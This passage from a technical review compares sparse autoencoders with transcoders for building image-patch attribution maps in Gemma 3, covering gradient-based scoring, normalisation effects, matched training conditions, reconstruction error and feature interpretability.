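The third dictionary gives the patch a higher score under either rule because it splits the output into parts that oppose each other, even though the patch is no more important than before. Absolute values make the score depend on this split only if the researcher takes them feature by feature. Taking the absolute value of a patch's total changes how the map ranks opposing patches, but that total still depends only on $h$, $e$ and $b$.

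Both rules are common in related work. Marks and colleagues keep the features whose estimated effect is large in absolute value. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) scores transcoder features together with error terms and keeps the top $K$ features in each layer as candidates for a circuit. Yang and colleagues limit their graphs for Gemma to 7,500 feature nodes.

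The result also fails if the researcher replaces Gemma's MLPs with the dictionaries and takes gradients through the altered network. The SAE and the transcoder then have different gradients, so the maps differ by $\sum_l h \cdot (g_{\text{TC}} - g_{\text{SAE}})$ even with perfect reconstruction and no bias. Each dictionary's feature directions affect its map through the gradient, because a dictionary can respond differently from the MLP to small changes in the input.

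A researcher can use a dictionary in the computation without changing the network's output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) adds an SAE's reconstruction to the activation and subtracts a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. This leaves the forward pass unchanged while letting gradients reach the features. Marks and colleagues point out that a researcher can also run the unmodified model and compute a feature's gradient as the dot product of its decoder vector and the ordinary gradient. The published patch score contains this dot product, which is consistent with Damianos and colleagues having used an unmodified Gemma but does not prove that they did.

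Finally, both dictionaries have to approximate the same vector, as those in the Gemma comparison do. An SAE on the residual stream would have a different $h$ and $g$, so its map would not converge with a transcoder's.

Damianos and colleagues write that they "aggregate" contributions across all features and layers to get the patch scores. This suggests a plain sum, but they do not say whether they took absolute values first, kept only some features or computed gradients through a replaced model.

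### Before or after the normalisation

In Gemma 3, each MLP is followed by a normalisation called RMSNorm (*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, 2026), which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The model then adds the normalised vector to the residual stream. "MLP output" can therefore mean the vector before or after normalisation, and a dictionary could be trained on either.

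The choice has a large effect on the summed score. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) explains, the result of RMSNorm does not change when its input is rescaled. Doubling $h$ before the normalisation therefore leaves the logit as it was, and so does making $h$ slightly longer. The slope of the logit along $h$ is then zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

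$$h \cdot g = 0, \qquad S_p = -\sum_l (e + b)\cdot g$$

This too is a derivation. If the dictionaries approximate the vector before the normalisation and the gradients are ordinary, the signed map consists entirely of errors and biases. For example, if $h = (3,1)$, the gradient might be $(1,-3)$. The features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then contribute 3 and −3, while $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ contribute −2 and 2, so each pair sums to zero. A perfect dictionary without a bias would give every patch a score of zero.

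After the normalisation, $h \cdot g$ is generally not zero. It is also generally not zero before the normalisation if the researcher freezes the normalisation factor, as Yang and colleagues do for their graphs. Damianos and colleagues do not say whether they trained the dictionaries and took the gradient before or after the normalisation. This matters more than it would for most models, because only errors and biases would remain if $h \cdot g$ were zero.

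### Checks that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a third map, $G_p = \sum_l h \cdot g$, tested on the same pictures and words as the other two. If ablating its top patches lowers the target's probability as much as ablating the transcoder's does, the transcoder adds nothing to the map, even if its features are useful for other purposes. If the transcoder's map does better than both the SAE's and the third map, the transcoder's errors or biases are filtering out something misleading, or the scores are not plain sums. If the SAE's map does worse than the other two, its reconstruction probably loses relevant evidence. The third map would be blank unless the researcher takes $h$ after the normalisation or freezes the normalisation factor.

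This baseline uses a gradient, so it only approximates the effect of an intervention. Marks and colleagues found such estimates mostly accurate for SAE features and error terms in a small text model, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared estimates with exact interventions on SAE features in GPT-2 Small and found that correcting for curvature cut the average error in layer 9 by 85.5%. However, summing a separate curvature term for each feature would make the total depend on how a dictionary divides the output, because the sum would leave out interactions between features. Any comparison with the plain map should therefore use the same order of approximation throughout.

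Scoring the error and the bias separately would show where two maps diverge. For each dictionary, the parts have to satisfy

$$G_p = S_p + \sum_l e\cdot g + \sum_l b \cdot g$$

up to rounding. If they don't, the scores are not plain signed sums with the gradient of the unmodified model, or there is a mistake in the code. If they do, the researcher can rank patches by the error term alone and see whether it is concentrated on the object. Marks and colleagues already treat errors as separate nodes in their circuits. In their model, removing the errors of MLPs and attention sublayers did less damage than removing those of the residual stream, but the model was small and processed only text.

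Google's published dictionaries for Gemma 3-4B-IT would allow a partial test, since they include MLP-output SAEs at four depths, from 25% to 85% of the way through the network. Some of the transcoders are skip transcoders, whose extra linear path would need its own term in the equation. The researcher would also have to confirm that the SAE and the transcoder both approximate the output before normalisation, or both after it.

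A rank correlation between the two maps would show how similar they are overall, but it has to come with a count of shared top patches. Suppose two maps of 256 patches agree completely, except that one map's ranks 1 to 10 are the other's ranks 11 to 20, and the reverse. Their top-ten sets have no patch in common, yet Spearman's rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 20 \times 10^2}{256\,(256^2 - 1)} \approx 0.999$$

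Small errors could therefore produce a large difference in a ten-patch ablation if the highest patch scores are close together. A low correlation would mean that errors and biases are large enough to change the ranking of patches across the whole map, or that the scores are not plain sums.

To compare the features themselves, the researcher cannot add them all up. One option is to build each map from only the ten features per layer with the largest absolute contributions, and use ten random active features as a control. Another is to count how many features account for 50%, 80% or 90% of the total absolute attribution, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does for SAEs in language models. The selection rule must be the same for both dictionaries and fixed before the ablation test.

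Maps built from selected features are also less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in small text models and checked which features the next layer's top-k SAE selected. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs. When it changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in activations. A slightly different image could also change which features enter a patch map.

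*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that retraining can also change the selected features, even when reconstruction appears to have converged. Two such runs would give nearly the same summed map but possibly quite different maps from selected features. The researcher should therefore compare the difference between SAEs and transcoders with the difference between two runs of the same method.

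## Whether the two dictionaries are matched

If the Gemma maps are plain sums, they differ only in each dictionary's reconstruction error and constant term, both of which depend on training. Differences in settings or training data could then determine whether an SAE or a transcoder does better on the ablation test, regardless of which tool is better in general. To compare the tools themselves, a researcher has to keep the rest of the training equal.

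### What has to be equal

| Condition | How a mismatch could change the map | Gemma comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The dictionaries would rebuild different vectors, and the scores would use different gradients | MLP output for both |
| Number of features | The larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a rare object, and so to score its patches correctly | 40,960 each |
| Active features per token | The dictionary with fewer would lose more on crowded patches than on plain ones | At most 64 each |
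| Training data | The dictionary with less training on pictures would rebuild image tokens less accurately | Apparently the same |
| Unused features | The dictionary with more of them is smaller in practice than on paper | No figure for the SAE |
| Error on image tokens | Any error along the gradient changes a patch's score directly | No figure for either |

A token can have fewer than 64 active features, because top-k selection keeps the 64 largest values but ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Damianos and colleagues report that rare words activated an average of 49.4 transcoder features per layer and common words 35.4. These appear to be averages per occurrence, in which case the transcoder often activated fewer than 64 features. If the SAE came closer to the limit, it represented each token with more features than the transcoder did.

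The mix of training data probably matters as well as the amount, since Yang and colleagues found lower errors when they added images. Two dictionaries could each train on 500 million tokens and still differ on image tokens if more of one dictionary's tokens came from images.

Unused features count toward a dictionary's size but never contribute to a score. In the transcoders Yang and colleagues trained, unused features were much more common in early layers, such as layer 3, than in middle layers. They suggest that the early layers may hold densely packed information from the image encoder, or may need a much larger dictionary. If an SAE had more unused features in those layers than the transcoder, it would probably miss more of those layers' output, and its map would depend more on the later layers.

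Damianos and colleagues don't report unused features directly. They sort a layer's transcoder features by how many different words each one fired on, and the groups add up to exactly 40,960, with no group for zero. Taken literally, these counts mean that every transcoder feature was in use. The paper gives no such count for the SAE.

The near-duplicate visual features that Yang and colleagues saw don't change a summed map, because three copies of a feature, each at a third of the strength, add up to the same vector as one. They matter if a researcher keeps only the strongest features, because all three copies may fall below a cut-off that a single feature would pass.

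### What the Gemma figures show

Damianos and colleagues give the fraction of variance unexplained, averaged over all layers.

| Sparsity setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top-32 | 0.051 | not given |
| Top-64 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Top-128 | 0.049 | not given |
| Top-256 | 0.054 | not given |
| L1 penalty | 0.078 | not given |

The SAE reconstructs slightly better on average than the top-64 transcoder, so there is no reason to expect a better map from the transcoder based on reconstruction. But the gap of 0.001 is too small to mean much. The top-256 transcoder did worse than the top-64 one by 0.005, five times that gap, even though a dictionary with more active features should be able to reconstruct at least as well. The difference between the two transcoders probably reflects how the training went.

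The table also shows five settings for transcoders and one for SAEs. Damianos and colleagues chose 64 active features because that worked well for transcoders. An SAE might do better with another number, so equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison.

An average over layers can also hide differences that matter for a map, because it weights all layers equally. The last layer's features add nothing to a patch score, while a layer with a large gradient strongly influences the map.

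The most serious gap is that the figures do not separate image tokens from text tokens. Suppose image and text tokens each account for half of the variance, and the errors are as follows.

| Invented errors | Image tokens | Text tokens | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| SAE | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.048 |

These dictionaries would match the published averages, but the SAE would leave more than twice as much variance unexplained on the image tokens, which make up the map. The reverse is equally possible, in which case the transcoder would have produced the more effective maps in the examples despite larger errors on those tokens.

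Long vectors can distort the figure too, because it squares lengths. If one token in a hundred has an MLP output ten times as long as the others, it counts about as much as the other 99 together. A dictionary that reconstructs those few tokens well can score well even if it reconstructs ordinary patches poorly.

For a stronger comparison, a researcher could train SAEs and transcoders with different numbers of active features, tune both equally carefully, and plot the ablation effect against the error on image tokens in every layer. If SAEs and transcoders with equal errors had equal effects, the transcoders' advantage in the published examples would probably come from training. If transcoders still did better, average error could not explain it, although the errors might still differ in direction.

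### Which tool reconstructs better

*DifFRACT* comes closest to that design. It found that transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It trained three dictionaries of each kind at every location tested, with increasingly strong sparsity penalties, and treated image and text tokens separately at three depths. SAEs and transcoders therefore each have a curve of error against the number of active features for image tokens alone.

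The Gemma comparison lacks separate curves for image tokens like those for FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 curves don't apply directly to Gemma, because FLUX.1's image tokens are patches of a picture that the model is still generating from noise, whereas Gemma's come from an encoder that has already processed a finished photograph.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons of SAEs and transcoders at the same site in language models, and points to two studies with opposite rankings. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that their lead grew with model size. *Gemma Scope* reports that transcoders did worse than SAEs in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it compared.

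Both studies measured how much the model's loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the true output, at a given number of active features, but they used different models and training methods. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers may tune the training on the tool they are developing. The study that favours transcoders acknowledges doing this, and Google's researchers list it among the possible reasons for the disagreement. The five transcoder settings in the Gemma 3 table raise the same concern.

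A third study shows that the answer can depend on the type of transcoder. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* trained all its dictionaries on the same data. With 64 active features in Pythia-160M, the SAE raised the model's loss by 0.79%, a plain transcoder by 1.46%, and a skip transcoder, which adds a linear path, by 0.59%. With 32 active features, the increases were 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73%. The formula in the Gemma comparison has no extra linear path, so the plain transcoder is the relevant comparison, and it raised the loss more than the SAE did in both cases.

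Shabalin and Piotrowski found that reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions can also rank methods in opposite orders. Neither measurement is specific to the target word of a patch map, so a dictionary might preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text and still miss the part of an image token that leads to "boat".

### Which tool has more readable features

A feature is readable, or interpretable, if a short description predicts when it is active. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* tested this with a language model, which read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the feature was active anywhere in a new passage (detection) and, in a separate test, whether the highlighted words in a new passage were the ones that activated it (fuzzing).

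| Pythia-160M | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 32 active | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| Transcoder, 32 active | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| SAE, 64 active | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Transcoder, 64 active | 77.5% | 83.7% |

The scores are averages over about 500 features. Plain and skip transcoders of a given size generally had more readable features than SAEs that raised the model's loss by the same amount. Descriptions of transcoder features also remained more accurate on passages where the feature was only weakly active, which suggests that fewer transcoder features mix several meanings.

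An earlier test with a human rater, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found a much smaller difference. The rater looked at 50 random features from each dictionary in one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which dictionary they came from, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. With samples of this size, that gap could easily arise by chance. The SAE in this test decomposed the MLP's input, so the two dictionaries did not share a site.

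All of these tests used text. A feature that is easy to describe from passages may be hard to describe from image patches, because attention can bring in the evidence from another part of the image.

### Why few features fire on only one word

In a count covering words and word pieces, Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a Gemma transcoder fired on a single token.

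| Different tokens that activated the feature | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 to 20 | 14,903 |
| 21 to 100 | 21,045 |
| 101 to 500 | 3,762 |
| 501 to 2,412 | 1,201 |
| All 2,413 | 45 |

The test is even stricter than it looks, because a single activation on a token seems to be enough to count. Even if every feature fired on the fewest tokens its row allows, each of the 2,413 tokens would have activated about 650 features on average. A single occurrence of a token can activate at most 64, so the table must combine activations from many occurrences. A feature that fires strongly on "dog" a thousand times and weakly on "frog" once would appear to have two meanings.

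In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which some neurons respond to a single meaning across many different words. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, such as "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss". Another responds to the moral at the end of a children's story, which can contain almost any word.

A feature can also pass the test without having a single meaning. For example, one that fires only on "crane" may respond to both the bird and the machine. In the blind rating on Pythia-410M, 16 of the interpretable SAE features fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features. The SAE would score clearly higher on the single-token count, although the rater found slightly more of the transcoder's features interpretable.

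The Gemma count is therefore weak evidence of how many transcoder features have a single meaning. Damianos and colleagues did not publish the same count for the SAE, so we can't use the count to explain why the maps differ. It also appears to cover words rather than image tokens, which have no vocabulary entries to count, but the patch map uses the features only at image positions.

### Whether the features are the model's own units

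A readable feature may still be a researcher's way of dividing up the activity, with no counterpart in the model. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows the true units, so Korznikov and colleagues built a model whose units are known.

The model has five layers, uses vectors of 256 numbers, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active for each token and sets the rest to zero. The MLP output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, one for each active neuron. In an automated test with a chance level of 0.5, the neurons scored 0.866 for interpretability, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

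Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, the same numbers as the MLP itself. For each true output vector $v_i$ they found the learned decoder vector $d_j$ closest to it in direction, and averaged over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction. With random directions, the score would be about 0.24.

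| | Normalised reconstruction error | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder was clearly better on both measures, though far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It was also better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features to 4 or 16, and when they enforced sparsity in two other ways.

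They attribute the result to the training target. An SAE can reconstruct outputs with convenient directions that the MLP doesn't use, while a transcoder has to reproduce how the MLP responds to its inputs. They also argue that the transcoder had the harder task.

In this model, however, the transcoder's task may have been easier. The true MLP selects its 8 neurons by applying a linear map to the input and keeping the largest results, and a transcoder can do exactly the same. The SAE receives only the sum, and must use one linear map to identify which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors went into it. Its decoder could hold the true directions, but its encoder may not be able to detect which of them are present. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results that support this, since a linear map can need much longer vectors for this task than a search for the sparsest combination does. Changing the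 number of active features does not remove this disadvantage.

Gemma's MLPs were not built to be sparse, so a transcoder cannot copy them as directly as it can copy the small model's. The SAE's reconstruction error was also almost four times the transcoder's in the small model, whereas the two are about equal in Gemma. The small model still gives some reason to expect that transcoders recover more of the true units than SAEs do.

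The nearest evidence for Gemma 3 4B itself comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who compared transcoder features with single MLP neurons. In a top-64 transcoder for layer 22, about 8,100 of roughly 32,000 features closely matched a neuron, and these accounted for 25% of activations. Some of the other features may be real combinations of neurons, but their instability under retraining is a reason to doubt that the model divides its computation that way. The comparison did not include an SAE, so it does not show whether SAEs or transcoders come closer to the model's own computation.

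In the same study, the transcoder had many features that a person can easily name but that correspond to no single neuron. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted each phrase, then checked what activated them most strongly. The phrase itself activated the transcoder feature most strongly in 75.6% of cases, but almost never did so for the neuron.

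### Why none of these tests measures a patch map

Even a perfect dictionary can produce an unfaithful map. Suppose a researcher used the small model's true neurons as the dictionary. Its features would be readable, and it would reconstruct the output without error. But its summed map would be identical to one from a dictionary of meaningless directions that also reconstructed the output without error. Both maps would be wrong in the same way wherever the gradient poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

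The choice of features affects a map built from only the strongest ones. But even a readable feature that is a true unit of the model can fire on a different patch from the evidence that activated it, and the map would then mark the wrong patch. Han and colleagues, for example, traced a "Despair" feature to pills elsewhere in the picture.
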